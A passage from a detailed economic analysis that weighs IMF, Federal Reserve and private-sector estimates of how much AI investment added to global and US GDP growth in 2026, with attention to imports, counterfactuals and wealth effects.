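Most of the total comes from emerging Asia, and China and India make up four fifths of that group, so the result depends on whether the lower range applies to them. China has a large AI industry of its own, so a boost of a few tenths of a point is believable. For India, which exports little AI hardware, 0.8 point in 2026 would be hard to explain. Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and the other emerging economies that export the hardware have a combined weight of about 2.5%. If Georgieva meant only those economies, the effect on global growth would fall to between 0.05 and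 0.1 point, nearly all of it from advanced Asia. Applying the ranges to whole regions therefore probably makes the estimate too high.

The result is too low because the calculation leaves out the rest of the world, including construction in Texas, chip design in California, chip-making machines from the Netherlands and server assembly in Mexico. If the ranges do measure productivity gains over several years, the result is weak evidence for either a higher or a lower 2026 figure.

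Both calculations give a few tenths of a percentage point, but that is weak confirmation, since they measure overlapping things and omit different ones. Adding them would count some value added twice. When Microsoft buys a Taiwanese server, the $330 billion includes the full price, and the boost to advanced Asia would also include Taiwan's value added from making it.

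## Estimating growth without the AI boom

Builders, lenders and central banks would have acted differently without the AI boom. So even if AI investment contributes 0.3 percentage point to global growth, growth without the boom would not necessarily be 0.3 point lower.

Leaving AI products out of a total does not show what the total would have been without the boom. In October, Tenreyro said that global trade rose 8.3% between 2023 and 2025, and that the figure would be closer to 4.6% without AI-related products, according to AFP's *Leaders weigh 'huge benefit', risks of AI for global economy* (2026). AI-related products therefore accounted for about 45% of the increase. But without the boom, chipmakers would have sold some of the same memory to phone makers, so trade would probably have grown by more than 4.6%.

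### What would have happened instead

Without the boom, some credit would have gone to other projects, as would some workers and electricity. Georgieva (2026) writes in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* that the largest cloud companies' share of new investment-grade bonds (those that rating agencies consider fairly safe) rose from under 1% to 10% in two years. Without those bonds, investors would have lent more to other borrowers, probably at lower interest rates.

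Central banks could cancel much of the boom's effect on growth. If AI companies spend an extra $100 billion in a country where everyone already has a job, prices rise, the central bank raises interest rates, and home buyers and other companies cut back by nearly $100 billion. AI's contribution to growth would still be large, even though its effect on growth would be close to zero. But in the July forecast, IMF staff assumed that policy rates in the United States and the euro area would stay roughly steady after subtracting expected inflation, so this offset was probably weak in the baseline.

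Without the boom, by contrast, lower share prices would reduce spending. In a January 2026 blog post, the IMF valued the US stock market at 226% of GDP. If shares were worth 10% less without the boom, their owners would be poorer by about 23% of US GDP. If those owners spent 2 cents less for each dollar of lost wealth, their spending would be lower by almost 0.5% of GDP. The 2 cents is an assumption, and foreign owners would make some of the cuts abroad.

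The estimate also depends on whether the boom never began or began and then stopped. The table below uses the capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, world GDP of $118.2 trillion, and a made-up figure of $150 billion a year for spending without a boom. It ignores price changes and all the side effects above.

| | Spending in 2025 | Spending in 2026 | Contribution to 2026 growth (points) |
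|---|---|---|---|
| Actual spending and plans | $410bn | $740bn | 0.28 |
| The boom never began | $150bn | $150bn | 0 |
| Spending stopped rising after 2025 | $410bn | $410bn | 0 |
| Spending collapsed in 2026 | $410bn | $150bn | −0.22 |

Growth in 2026 would be 0.28 percentage point lower if the AI boom had never begun. It would be 0.5 point lower if the boom had collapsed at the start of the year, because the companies would also have cut the spending that was already in 2025's GDP. An estimate of how much an AI crash would reduce growth therefore can't be used to measure how much AI is adding to growth now.

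### Countries that beat their forecasts

Economists can also compare countries that gained a lot from the boom with countries that gained little. In the first quarter, growth in the four leading exporters of AI hardware beat the IMF's April forecasts by an average of 4.4 percentage points at an annual rate, while growth in the rest of the world fell short by 0.3 points.

South Korea is the most convincing case. It relies heavily on energy from the Middle East, so the war should have hurt it, but it grew at an annual rate of 7.5%, while the IMF had forecast 1.8%. The IMF attributed this mainly to exports of chips and AI hardware. South Korea alone doesn't explain why the four economies beat their forecasts by an average of 4.4 points. If that is a simple average, the other three beat theirs by about 4 points on average.

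Petya Koeva Brooks, deputy director of the IMF's research department, said the surprise for staff since April was the strength of AI investment, according to Axios' *AI is creating economic winners, says IMF*. This is strong evidence that AI demand raised growth in these economies, but it doesn't show by how much, because a forecast error includes only what forecasters failed to expect. If staff had correctly predicted a 5-point boost from AI, the error would have been zero.

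Errors in forecasting the war's effects also affect the comparison. In April, the IMF assumed that disruptions would fade by mid-year, and a country could beat its forecast by coping better than expected with expensive energy. Germany grew at 1.4%, twice the forecast, thanks to net exports. The IMF's explanations for the good quarter worldwide include renewable energy, economies that use less energy than they used to, government support and strong domestic demand in some countries.

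The two averages also don't match the global result. The four exporters have about 4% of world GDP at purchasing-power weights, so errors of +4.4 and −0.3 points would put global growth about 0.1 point below forecast. Global growth was actually 3.0%, 0.3 point above the 2.7% forecast. The most likely explanation is that the IMF used simple averages, which give China the same weight as Malta. China has about a fifth of world GDP and also beat its forecast, growing at 8.1%, which the IMF attributed to public infrastructure as well as high-tech manufacturing and exports. The −0.3 average therefore isn't evidence that the world economy outside the four exporters was weaker than expected.

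The effect on global growth for the year is small in any case. Growth that is 4.4 percentage points faster at an annual rate leaves GDP about 1.1% higher after one quarter. If the four exporters kept that gain for the rest of 2026, they would add about 0.04 percentage point to global growth.

The United States grew by 2.1% instead of the forecast 2.5%, despite strong business investment, because imports surged and consumers spent less freely. AI may still have helped the American economy, since a forecast error for a whole country reveals little about one part of its spending.

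Comparing exporters with other countries also can't show whether the boom raised global growth or shifted it between countries. If data center operators outbid a carmaker for chips, the chipmaker's country may gain while the carmaker's country loses. Kurtenbach reports that the October WEO describes growth as "being reallocated across countries according to their exposure" to the war and to AI demand.

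### Forecasts that the IMF revised

In July, the IMF raised South Korea's growth forecast for 2026 from 1.9% to 2.6% and its forecast for 2027 by 0.4 point. It attributed this to AI hardware exports and investment, according to the summary of its press briefing. In October, it raised the 2026 forecast again, to 3.3%, for a total increase of 1.4 points. South Korea has a weight of less than 2% in global growth, so that increase adds less than 0.03 point to the global forecast.

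The July revision and the first-quarter surprise are largely the same evidence. An annual rate of 7.5% is about 1.8% growth in the quarter, and the forecast was less than 0.5%. If nothing else had changed, South Korea's GDP would have stayed about 1.4% above the forecast all year, and staff would have raised their forecast for annual growth by about 1.4 points. They raised it by half as much, so they probably expected slower growth in the remaining quarters than they had before.

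Revisions for other countries are harder to credit to AI. In July, the IMF raised its forecasts for Thailand and Vietnam by 0.4 point each, but Thailand had also introduced emergency fiscal measures and Vietnam had strong domestic demand. It raised Brazil's forecast by 0.5 point, although Brazil has no notable AI industry. It cut Mexico's by 0.4 point because of a weak first quarter and a long review of the country's trade agreement with the United States and Canada, even though Mexican factories assemble many of the servers that Americans buy.

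Comparing groups of countries gives limited evidence of how growth would have looked without the AI boom. The July update compares forecast revisions since January, before the war, for energy importers, energy exporters and the four AI hardware exporters. Economies closely tied to the technology supply chain got upgrades even when they depended on energy that passes through the Strait of Hormuz, while other energy importers mostly got downgrades. That suggests that AI demand outweighed the war in some places. But the revisions leave out the part of the boom that staff already expected in January, when the IMF's blog post called investment in information technology a key driver of growth.

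### How much growth the war cost

Lawder describes strong AI investment as offsetting the energy shock. The IMF estimated that this shock, caused by the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, would have cut global growth by 0.9 percentage point in 2026 if energy supplies hadn't adjusted, according to Xinhua. Adjustments in energy markets and a world economy that needs less oil reduced the loss to about 0.3 point.

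The change in the IMF's forecast since January does not isolate AI's effect. In January, the IMF expected global growth of 3.3% in 2026. Subtracting 0.3 point for the strait gives 3.0%, and the October forecast is 3.1%, so other developments since January added about 0.1 point. Because of rounding, the true amount could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.25 point. This remainder combines stronger AI investment with everything else that changed, from Chinese infrastructure to Mexican trade talks, and it excludes the AI boom already in the January forecast.

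Comparing growth with the previous year's doesn't isolate the effect of AI investment either. Growth slowed by 0.4 percentage point from 2025, slightly more than the estimated effect of closing the strait. AI investment could still have raised growth, but only if something else lowered it by about as much.

The IMF estimates that changes in energy supply and use saved 0.6 point of growth, so they, like the AI boom, "kept" growth near 3%. If removing the AI boom would reduce growth by 0.3 point and removing the energy adjustments would reduce it by 0.6 point, growth near 3% depends on both. But their combined effect may not equal the sum of the two. Without AI's demand for electricity and its pressure on prices, the energy shock might have done less damage, and central banks would have had more room to cut interest rates.

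Much of the offsetting happens only in the world total. The Middle East and Central Asia produce roughly 7.5% of world GDP, and in July the IMF expected the region's growth to fall from 3.7% in 2025 to 0.7% in 2026, which would take more than 0.2 percentage points off global growth. Server sales in Taiwan can make up for that loss in the global average without helping the people affected by it, such as gas workers in Qatar.

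### What the baseline assumes about AI

IMF staff assume that the AI boom will moderate from its current pace. The reports don't give a path for AI spending, so this could mean that spending grows more slowly, levels off or falls. If the four American companies increased their capital expenditure by 20% in 2027, to a record $888 billion, the increase of $148 billion would be less than half of the increase in 2026, and the contribution to growth would also fall by more than half.

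Global growth can still rise to 3.4% in 2027 because of the expected recovery from the war. In the July forecast, growth in the Middle East and Central Asia rises from 0.7% in 2026 to 6.5% in 2027, which adds about 0.4 percentage points to global growth, enough to explain the whole increase. In October, the IMF forecast that growth in advanced economies would slow from 2.1% in 2026 to 1.9% in 2027. This slowdown is consistent with a weaker AI boom but doesn't prove that it is the cause.

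In July, staff also assumed "no exogenous boost to productivity growth". Exogenous means put into the forecast from outside, so the assumption rules out only an extra gain that staff would add because they expect one from AI, for example by assuming that chatbots make office workers 1% more productive. Productivity can still rise in the forecast because companies invest or past trends continue, and the July update cites strong productivity as one reason for its American forecast.

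It isn't clear whether the October baseline keeps this assumption. Kurtenbach reports the moderating boom but not how the baseline treats productivity. 中国证券报 reports that the October WEO describes the timing and size of AI's effect on supply as uncertain, and that its optimistic scenario has larger and earlier productivity gains than the baseline. This wording could mean that the baseline includes some gains from AI, or it could be a loose comparison with a baseline that includes none.

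The difference may not matter much for 2026, because hardware orders affect GDP long before most companies have reorganized their work around AI. In October, Georgieva wrote that future productivity gains could add about half a percentage point a year to global growth over the next decade. That would make world GDP about 5% larger by the end of the decade, but the estimate doesn't cover how much AI is adding in 2026.

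### The IMF's AI scenarios

The IMF also uses models to estimate how GDP would differ if AI did better or worse than the baseline assumes. Box 1.2 of *A New Global Economic Landscape Slowly Takes Shape* (2025), the opening chapter of the IMF's October 2025 WEO, describes the method. Staff use a model with ten regions, in which central banks react to inflation. They add changes to the baseline one at a time, such as higher tariffs and then tighter credit, and report how each affects GDP.

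| Published | Change from the baseline | Reported effect on the world |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI brings moderately more investment and productivity | GDP 0.3% higher in 2026 and about 1.4% higher in the long term |
| October 2025, as described in January 2026 | AI shares fall moderately and credit tightens | Growth 0.4% lower |
| January 2026 | AI starts to deliver productivity gains | Activity 0.3% higher in 2026 |
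| October 2026 | AI investment earns high returns | GDP 0.6% higher by 2029 |
| October 2026 | AI investment declines | GDP 0.4% lower by 2028 |
| October 2026 | The boom turns into a crash | Growth up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 |

#### Levels and growth rates

Most of these figures describe the level of GDP compared with the baseline. The effect on growth depends on how quickly GDP moves away from that baseline. The next table shows possible paths for two of the October 2026 scenarios. Only the +0.6% in 2029 and the −0.4% in 2028 come from reports about the IMF's work, and the other values are illustrative.

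| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High returns: GDP compared with baseline | +0.2% | +0.4% | +0.6% |
| High returns: effect on growth (points) | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Declining investment: GDP compared with baseline | −0.2% | −0.4% | −0.4% |
| Declining investment: effect on growth (points) | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

In the declining-investment case, growth is back to normal by 2029, but world GDP is still 0.4% below the baseline. In the first year of a scenario, the effects on the level of GDP and on growth are almost equal, which may be why the IMF's January blog post described the AI stock correction as cutting growth by 0.4%.

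#### The October 2025 scenarios

That 0.4% reflects more than the effect of AI. In the scenario, the extra interest that companies pay compared with safe borrowers rises for two years, by 0.5 percentage point in advanced economies and China and by 1 point in other emerging markets. Staff also included a modest fall in US share prices, only part of which was a correction of AI stocks. The box combines these changes with higher government bond yields, and together they reduce world investment by 3% and GDP by 0.6% in 2026. The 0.4% is presumably the part that comes from tighter credit and lower share prices. A much sharper fall in technology investment would reduce GDP by more, according to the blog post.

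In the optimistic AI layer, some countries, mainly the United States and China, invest more in computers and software, and AI slowly makes the whole world more productive. Total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labor and capital, rises by about 0.8% over ten years. The IMF placed this at the low end of existing estimates, and it is far less than Georgieva's half a point a year. Companies respond by investing more, which helps explain why GDP is about 1.4% higher in the long term, meaning at least 50 years ahead.

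The same layer raises world GDP by 0.3% in 2026. The January blog post gives the same figure for a scenario in which AI starts to raise productivity as promised, so the post probably repeats the earlier result. If so, most of the first-year effect must come from extra investment, since 0.8% spread evenly over a decade is only 0.08% a year.

#### The October 2026 scenarios

Box 1.2 of the October 2026 WEO includes AI scenarios and a scenario for commodity and bond markets. In the scenario with high AI returns, companies build more than in the baseline, and productivity improves sooner and by more. The United States and Asia gain the most. China's GDP ends up 0.7% higher because of domestic investment and the country's central place in Asian supply chains, according to China Securities Journal (中国证券报).

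The downside is less clear because published accounts differ. AFP reports that a decline in AI investment could reduce world GDP by 0.4% by 2028, but attributes this only to "an IMF report" released that week. *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (Phoenix, 2026), a Chinese article relaying a Wall Street Journal report, describes a scenario in which a crash lowers global growth in 2028 by as much as 1.3 percentage points. In this scenario, investors lose confidence because AI disappoints or AI companies earn much less than expected. American investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge and the dollar weakens.

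These figures can't both describe the same result. If growth in 2028 were 1.3 percentage points lower, GDP would be about 1.3% below the baseline that year, unless it had been above the baseline before. The smaller figure could be the effect of lower investment alone, with falling share prices and tighter credit accounting for the difference. It could also come from a separate, milder scenario. Or the 1.3 might be a difference in the level of GDP that someone reported as a growth rate, since the IMF titled the chart of these results "Impact of Scenarios on the Level of GDP".

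Phoenix also describes a scenario in which AI works as hoped but chipmakers and other suppliers can't keep up with demand. In the IMF's modeling, this raises inflation and interest rates and weakens growth in the short term, before the productivity gains arrive. The IMF stressed that the crash scenario isn't a forecast, and it didn't say which scenario was most likely.

### What a scenario without the boom would need

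These scenarios add to the boom, constrain its supplies or end it later, so none of them removes it from 2026. To estimate growth without it, IMF staff would have to choose a lower path for AI investment from an earlier date, such as 2023, and let trade, interest rates and exchange rates adjust in the model. They would also need to decide how much of the rise in share prices to remove. The difference between 2026 growth with and without the boom would then be the effect that Georgieva's statement implies.

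The October 2025 results allow a very rough substitute. In the optimistic AI layer, world investment rises by 1.5% over 2026 and 2027. Investment is about a quarter of world GDP, so this rise equals a little under 0.4% of GDP. It is accompanied by a 0.3% increase in GDP in 2026, or roughly 80 cents of extra GDP for each extra dollar of investment. If the same ratio held for the four companies' $330 billion increase in spending, that increase would have raised global growth in 2026 by about 0.2 percentage points.

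The ratio is crude because it compares two years of investment with one year of GDP and includes some productivity gains. It also comes from a modest increase in AI spending, whereas a boom as large as the real one would put more pressure on chip supplies, electricity and interest rates. Like the earlier calculation from the four companies' spending, it leaves out other buyers and gains in share prices.

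## How private-sector estimates compare

Almost all estimates of AI's contribution to growth from banks and research firms are for the United States, and they differ widely. Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (September 2026) puts the current net contribution to US growth at about 0.1 percentage point. In November, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimated that AI-related investment had added about 1.3 points to recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026).

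Both figures could be right. Goldman subtracts imported equipment, and Slok probably doesn't. They may also be referring to different quarters, and the contribution changes a lot from one quarter to the next.

### Counts that leave imports in

The best-known estimate, by the Harvard economist Jason Furman, is that investment in information processing equipment and software was only 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth (Fortune, 2025). Official figures in August 2025 showed growth of 1.1% at an annual rate, which implies that equipment and software contributed about 1 percentage point and the rest of the economy 0.1 point. But Furman added that without this spending, growth probably wouldn't have been close to zero.

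According to the same article, Renaissance Macro Research estimated that AI data centers had added more to GDP growth in 2025 than consumer spending had. That is possible even though consumer spending is two thirds of GDP, because a contribution to growth depends on how much spending rises.

*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses a longer list of categories. According to the Richmond Fed, the four categories are information processing equipment, software, research and development, and data center construction. Gizmodo reports the result as 39% of GDP growth in the third quarter of 2025. Growth that quarter was 4.4%, so AI would have contributed 1.7 percentage points, which is more than Slok's estimate from a year later, when companies were spending far more. It seems more likely that the 39% applies to the first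 three quarters together, when growth averaged 2.5%, which would make the contribution about 1 point.

Slok's 1.3 points looks like a gross count too. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that, in the government's first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. If each was about 2.5% of GDP, they added roughly 0.9 and 0.2 percentage points to growth. Including data center buildings and research would bring the total close to Slok's number.

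A gross count shows how much of the increase in American spending went to AI, and anyone can calculate it from the government's quarterly tables. But dividing it by GDP growth is misleading, because GDP excludes imports and the gross count includes them. Suppose companies spend an extra $100 billion on imported servers while GDP rises by $50 billion, all of it from restaurants and hospitals. The division would attribute 200% of the growth to AI, even though none of the servers were made in America.

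### Counts that subtract imports

Goldman has published low estimates for more than a year. In September 2025 its economists estimated that AI contributed about 0.1 percentage point to annualized growth, counting investment in equipment, structures and intellectual property, and net exports of AI-related goods and services (Fortune, 2025). They warned that imports supplied much of the investment surge and that companies seemed to have bought early to avoid higher tariffs.

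Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, later said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to US growth in 2025, according to Gizmodo. Tom's Hardware quotes him complaining of "a lot of misreporting". His colleague Joseph Briggs called the more popular account "a very intuitive story" and suggested that this had kept people from looking more closely. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* describes Goldman's view as perhaps the consensus among more sophisticated observers, but argues that it is incomplete.

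Goldman forecasts that AI will add 0.2 percentage point to US growth in 2027, or 0.6 point including semiconductor investment, according to Reuters' *AI to stay dominant force behind US business investment in 2027* (2026). Even without semiconductors, Goldman expects AI to supply 4.3 points of the 8% growth it forecasts for business investment, so AI could account for more than half of that growth while adding little to GDP growth.

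The estimates from Pantheon Macroeconomics, a research firm, fall in between. Fortune (2025) reported that in August 2025 its economists estimated AI-related spending had added half a percentage point to growth in the first half of the year, and that without it growth would have been 0.6% instead of 1.1%. By February 2026, Pantheon's Oliver Allen credited AI-related sectors with 0.3 point of the 2.5% average growth over the first three quarters of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Neither account explains how Pantheon treats imports.

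Knightley (2026), in *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, made three calculations for the bank ING, all for growth between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026:

- All information processing equipment, software and data center construction accounted for 50.2% of growth.
- Computers and software alone accounted for 44%. This leaves out medical instruments, photocopiers and other equipment with no particular link to AI.
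- The narrower measure accounted for 36% after subtracting net imports of computers and chips.

Knightley considers the last of these, 36%, the fairest, and rounds it down to about a third because some of the spending is on ordinary technology. Growth over those four quarters averaged about 2.3%, so 36% of it is roughly 0.8 percentage points. That is eight times Goldman's estimate, even though both subtract imports.

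*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve Board economists, also subtracts imports. It adds up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade in computers and their parts. Axios reports the results as 0.14 point for the last quarter of 2025 and 0.73 point for the first quarter of 2026.

The revised data for the third quarter of 2026 support Goldman's view. When the first figures came out in October, Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) described a large contribution from AI investment that became more modest after subtracting imports. The government then revised both AI investment and AI imports up. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) reports that the two are about equal in the new data, so they nearly cancel.

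Analysts at Euler (Эйлер) estimated that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 percentage points off that quarter's 4.3% growth, according to Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). The article wrongly concludes that AI investment is holding back American growth, because the same equipment also adds to investment. If the added investment is about equal to the imports subtracted, AI investment's gross contribution was also around 1.5 points, or 35% of growth, and its net contribution was close to zero.

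All estimates in this table are for the United States. An asterisk marks a figure converted from percentage points to a share of growth, or the reverse.

| Estimate | Published | Period | Spending counted | Imports subtracted? | Points of growth | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pantheon, in Fortune | Aug 2025 | First half of 2025 | AI-related spending | Unclear | 0.5 | 45%* |
| Furman, in Fortune | Oct 2025 | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | No | 1.0* | 92% |
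| Rubinton and Patro | Feb 2026 | Probably first three quarters of 2025 | The same, plus research and data centers | No | 1.0* | 39% |
| Pantheon, in Fortune | Feb 2026 | First three quarters of 2025 | AI-related sectors | Unclear | 0.3 | 12%* |
| Goldman, in Gizmodo | 2026 | 2025 | AI investment | Yes | About 0 | About 0 |
| Soto and colleagues | Jul 2026 | First quarter of 2026 | Software, data centers, power facilities, computers | Yes | 0.73 | 35%* |
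| Knightley | Aug 2026 | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centers | Yes | 0.8* | 36% |
| Goldman Sachs | Sep 2026 | "Current" | AI investment | Yes | 0.1 | About 5%* |
| Goldman, in Reuters | Nov 2026 | 2027 (forecast) | AI hardware and intellectual property | Yes | 0.2, or 0.6 with semiconductors | Not given |
| Slok, in EconoTimes | Nov 2026 | "Recent" | AI-related investment | Probably not | 1.3 | Not given |

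The estimates also use different units, which can mislead. Most of those above use annual rates, but the November chart on Econbrowser shows contributions within the quarter, so its bars are about a quarter as tall as they would be at annual rates. For example, BEA (2026) reported growth of 1.1% within the third quarter of 2025, which is 4.4% at an annual rate.

### Which imports belong to AI

Economists broadly agree that a net count should subtract the imports used in AI investment. But import statistics don't show which computers are for AI, so each economist has to decide how much to subtract.

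Soto and colleagues worry about subtracting too much, because households buy some of the imported computers, and those have nothing to do with AI investment. They therefore multiply the import share by a weight:

weight = imports of capital goods ÷ (imports of capital goods + imports of consumer goods)

They do the same for exports. If capital goods make up 60% of capital and consumer goods combined, only about 60% of computer imports are subtracted from AI's contribution. But the consumer goods in the formula include clothes, toys and medicines, and importing more of these doesn't mean a country buys fewer servers for its data centers. Businesses surely buy well over 60% of imported computing equipment by value during an AI boom, so this weight probably makes the net contribution too high.

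Their calculation also counts power facilities and data center buildings as AI investment but subtracts only computer imports. Axios reports that computer hardware makes up roughly half of the AI-related imports listed by Waugh at the Minneapolis Fed. Some of the other imports go into the buildings and power facilities that Soto and colleagues count, so not subtracting those imports also makes the net contribution too high.

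Chips cause the opposite problem. Goldman says that "semiconductor investment is undercounted in the business investment statistics". This could happen if a cloud company imports AI chips separately and has them built into its own servers. Customs officials record the import, but statisticians don't record the matching investment if they treat the chips as an intermediate input. This makes both the net count and measured GDP too low. Goldman's 2027 forecast of AI's contribution triples when semiconductors are included, which suggests that the effect is large.

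The "basically zero" figure therefore partly reflects what the official statistics capture. Goldman's economists think that AI adds more to American production than those statistics show, and their disagreement with Morningstar may be smaller than it appears from the headlines.

Stockpiling can also make a net count too low. Kommersant links the import surge in the third quarter of 2026 to a 15% tariff on polysilicon products that was due to take effect on December 4. Suppose a company imports $10 billion of chips early and leaves them in a warehouse. GDP doesn't change, because the imports and the addition to inventories cancel. But an economist who subtracts chip imports from spending on computers and software would find that AI had reduced GDP by $10 billion, because that spending doesn't include inventories. Econbrowser's October post names inventories as the main difference from the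 quarter before, so this may have happened to some extent, but the post doesn't say what the inventories contained.

Knightley has the different problem of removing price increases from the trade figures. The monthly US trade deficit in computers and chips rose from $20 billion to more than $40 billion in two years, but chip prices also rose sharply. Knightley adjusts for this with a producer price index for electronic components. If that index rose faster than the prices of imported servers, the adjustment understates real imports and overstates AI's net contribution. This could help explain why subtracting imports lowers Knightley's estimate by only about 0.2 point, while Soto and colleagues subtract 0.45 to 0.61 point even after applying their weight.

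### One quarter, five answers

These choices make a large difference in the first quarter of 2026, when the US economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1%. Soto and colleagues put the net contribution of AI-related investment at 0.73 percentage point after subtracting 0.45 point for net imports of computers, so the gross contribution was 1.18 points.

That total includes all software, from AI models to payroll systems. Real investment in software grew by about 9% a year from 2010 to 2024, according to Carson Group's *AI Showed Up In A Big Way In 2025 GDP Data*. Software is about 2.5% of GDP, so growth at that pace would contribute 2.5% × 9%, or roughly 0.22 percentage point. This is a reasonable estimate of what ordinary software adds, though a company that spends more on AI may spend less on its other programs.

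The last two rows of the table also remove the weight on imports, which is assumed to have been 60%. The full drag would therefore be 0.45 ÷ 0.6, or 0.75 point.

| First quarter of 2026 | Contribution (points) | Share of 2.1% growth |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | 1.18 | 56% |
| Net of weighted imports | 0.73 | 35% |
| Net of weighted imports, without ordinary software | 0.51 | 24% |
| Net of all computer imports | 0.43 | 20% |
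| Net of all computer imports, without ordinary software | 0.21 | 10% |

The same data can show AI accounting for more than half of growth or a tenth of it, depending on the calculation. The estimate in the last row is close to Goldman's. It could still be too low, because it leaves out chips that the investment statistics miss.

Knightley assumes that AI explains most of the recent increases in software spending. But according to Carson Group, software investment grew by 14% in 2025, only 5 points above its old pace of 9%. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 9.6%, barely above that pace. The assumption is much more plausible for hardware. Investment in computers and related equipment grew by 72% in 2025, and investment in IT equipment as a whole grew by 28%, compared with 6% a year before the boom.

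Data revisions also change the estimated share. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* quotes the same Federal Reserve series for the same quarter as 0.63 percentage point of 1.6% growth, or 39% instead of 35%. The different growth rates suggest that the post used an earlier version of the data.

### Why the share can exceed 100%

AI's share of growth depends as much on the rest of the economy as on AI. According to Axios, AI-related investment contributed a gross 0.75 percentage point to growth in the last quarter of 2025. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) put total growth that quarter at 0.5%, down from 0.7% in the government's second estimate and a higher figure in its first. The next table divides that 0.75 point by growth rates from several quarters.

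| Growth rate | Where it comes from | 0.75 point as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | Third quarter of 2025 | 17% |
| 2.1% | First quarter of 2026 | 36% |
| 0.7% | Fourth quarter of 2025, second estimate | 107% |
| 0.5% | Fourth quarter of 2025, third estimate | 150% |
| −0.6% | First quarter of 2025 | −125% |

A share above 100% means only that the combined contribution of the other parts of GDP, including imports, was negative. A negative share has no useful interpretation. In the last quarter of 2025, the net contribution was only 0.14 percentage point, but that was 28% of the quarter's growth.

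Furman's 92% figure is high in large part because the economy grew slowly in the first half of 2025. Growth was slow partly because companies were rushing to import goods ahead of tariffs. If the economy had grown by 3%, a contribution of 1 percentage point would have been a third of growth, and the calculation would probably have attracted much less attention.

Weak investment elsewhere also made AI look more important. Knightley reports that business investment outside technology and housing was lower than a year earlier in every quarter from the end of 2024 to the start of 2026, and thinks technology spending "effectively cannibalised" it. Allen reported that investment in equipment other than computers and communications gear fell by 17% in the last quarter of 2025. If AI projects took money and workers from those investments, growth without AI would have been higher than any of these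 estimates imply. But tariffs and high interest rates could have caused the same decline, and the timing alone is not enough to identify the cause.

### Adding the stock market

None of the investment counts includes the extra household spending caused by rising share prices. Knightley estimates this wealth effect separately, starting from household financial assets, which rose from $109 trillion to $142 trillion in the three and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

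Most of the gains went to rich households, who spend little of them. Knightley cites a Federal Reserve paper in which the top fifth of households by income spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth and the rest spend 7.5 cents. Assuming an average of 1.5 cents, he gets about $500 billion of extra spending since the end of 2022. That averages $144 billion a year, or 0.44% of GDP.

This figure may not measure growth. If households spent an extra $144 billion in each of those years, GDP was higher throughout, but the spending raised growth only in the first year. If their extra spending instead rose by about $144 billion each year, reaching $500 billion a year, it added around 0.44 point to annual growth. Economists usually express wealth effects as extra spending per year, which favors the second reading. Either way, the figure is closer to an upper limit, because the calculation credits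 AI with the entire rise in household financial assets, including new savings and gains on shares in banks and oil companies.

Edwards (2026), in *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks (like Nvidia)*, reports an estimate that AI capital spending and the wealth effect together drive a third of US growth. Knightley's estimate is also a third but covers investment alone, so the two figures do not confirm each other.

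### From American growth to world growth

Goldman's estimate of 0.1 point is consistent with Georgieva's claim, because imported servers still add to GDP in the countries that make them. AI investment could therefore add a great deal to world growth even if it added nothing to American growth.

The gross American estimates are therefore more useful for checking the IMF's claim, even though they are worse measures of American production. Multiplying them by the US share of world GDP at market exchange rates gives their size relative to the world economy. For the first quarter of 2026:

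1.18 points × 26.1% = 0.31 point of global growth

Without ordinary software, the result is 0.25 point. Quarterly figures range from 0.2 point at the end of 2025 to almost 0.4 point in the third quarter of 2026. These figures cover only investment in the United States, so Chinese and European data centers would add to them. Goldman's estimate of 0.1 point of net American growth, by contrast, comes to less than 0.03 point of world growth, because it leaves out everything Asia produces.

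The 0.31 point estimate is close to the 0.28 point from four companies' planned increase in capital spending. The two estimates overlap too much to count as independent evidence, though they have different faults. The company figures include a good deal of spending on things other than computing. According to Soto and colleagues, servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment, before depreciation, at the end of 2025.

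Private estimates for the whole world measure spending. Goldman puts global AI investment at $1.1 trillion in 2026 and $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). 陈 attributes a 2026 figure of more than $2 trillion to the IMF. The IMF figure must cover more kinds of spending, since forecasters could hardly disagree by $900 billion about a year that was mostly over.

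Goldman and IMF staff seem to have a real disagreement about 2027. Goldman's forecast implies that AI investment will rise by $700 billion in one year, equal to about 0.6% of 2025 world GDP before adjusting for prices. Goldman also expects AI investment to rise fastest, relative to the size of the economy, in the first half of 2027, while IMF staff assume that the boom will moderate. If Goldman is right, AI could add more to global growth in 2027 than in 2026, and the IMF's 3.4% growth forecast for 2027 may be too low, unless higher interest rates or chip prices offset the difference. But Goldman is unusually optimistic. Its forecast of 8% growth in US business investment is nearly double the 4.2% consensus.

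### The World Bank's productivity scenarios

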